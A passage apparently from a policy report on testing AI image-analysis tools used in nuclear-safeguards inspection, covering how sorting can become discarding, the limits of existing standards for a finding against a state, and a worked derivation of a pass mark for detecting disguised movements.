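| ISO/IEC 30107-3, adapted | Share of hidden movements ranked low, for each disguise | Share of hidden movements missed, for each disguise | Share of forged frames accepted, for each type of forgery |
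| Murphy and Barr | Monitoring of the tool's behaviour, no set test | The same | The same, with human review and a record of who is accountable |

Even sorting, which looks like the safest role, can turn into discarding without anyone deciding that it should. If the inspector has time to review only the first 10,000 of the year's million frames, the tool has in effect discarded the other 990,000. An inspectorate should therefore choose tests for a tool based on how inspectors use its output, regardless of what the manual calls it.

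The standards are less useful for a finding than the number of filled cells suggests. If the frame clearly shows a cylinder, the accused state will probably dispute the date, the place or the authenticity of the picture. Tests of the model are largely irrelevant to that dispute, and signed originals and a record of who handled them matter more. If the picture is unclear and the evidence is the tool's score, the model's error rates matter, but none of these standards sets a maximum error rate for one government to accuse another or gives the accused state a right to repeat the test.

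A pass mark would help most with discarding, and an inspectorate could derive one from its own goals. The IAEA's detection probability for high-risk cases is 90 per cent. Suppose, as a simplification, that the camera has to reach this figure on its own, and that the inspector recognises 95 per cent of the relevant movements the tool flags. The tool then has to flag at least 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or 94.7 per cent, of relevant movements, so it may miss no more than 5.3 per cent with any disguise in the test. To demonstrate that with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to flag all 56 of 56 independent staged movements with each disguise. Four disguises would require 224 movements, which a small team could probably stage in a few weeks in a mock-up of the hall.
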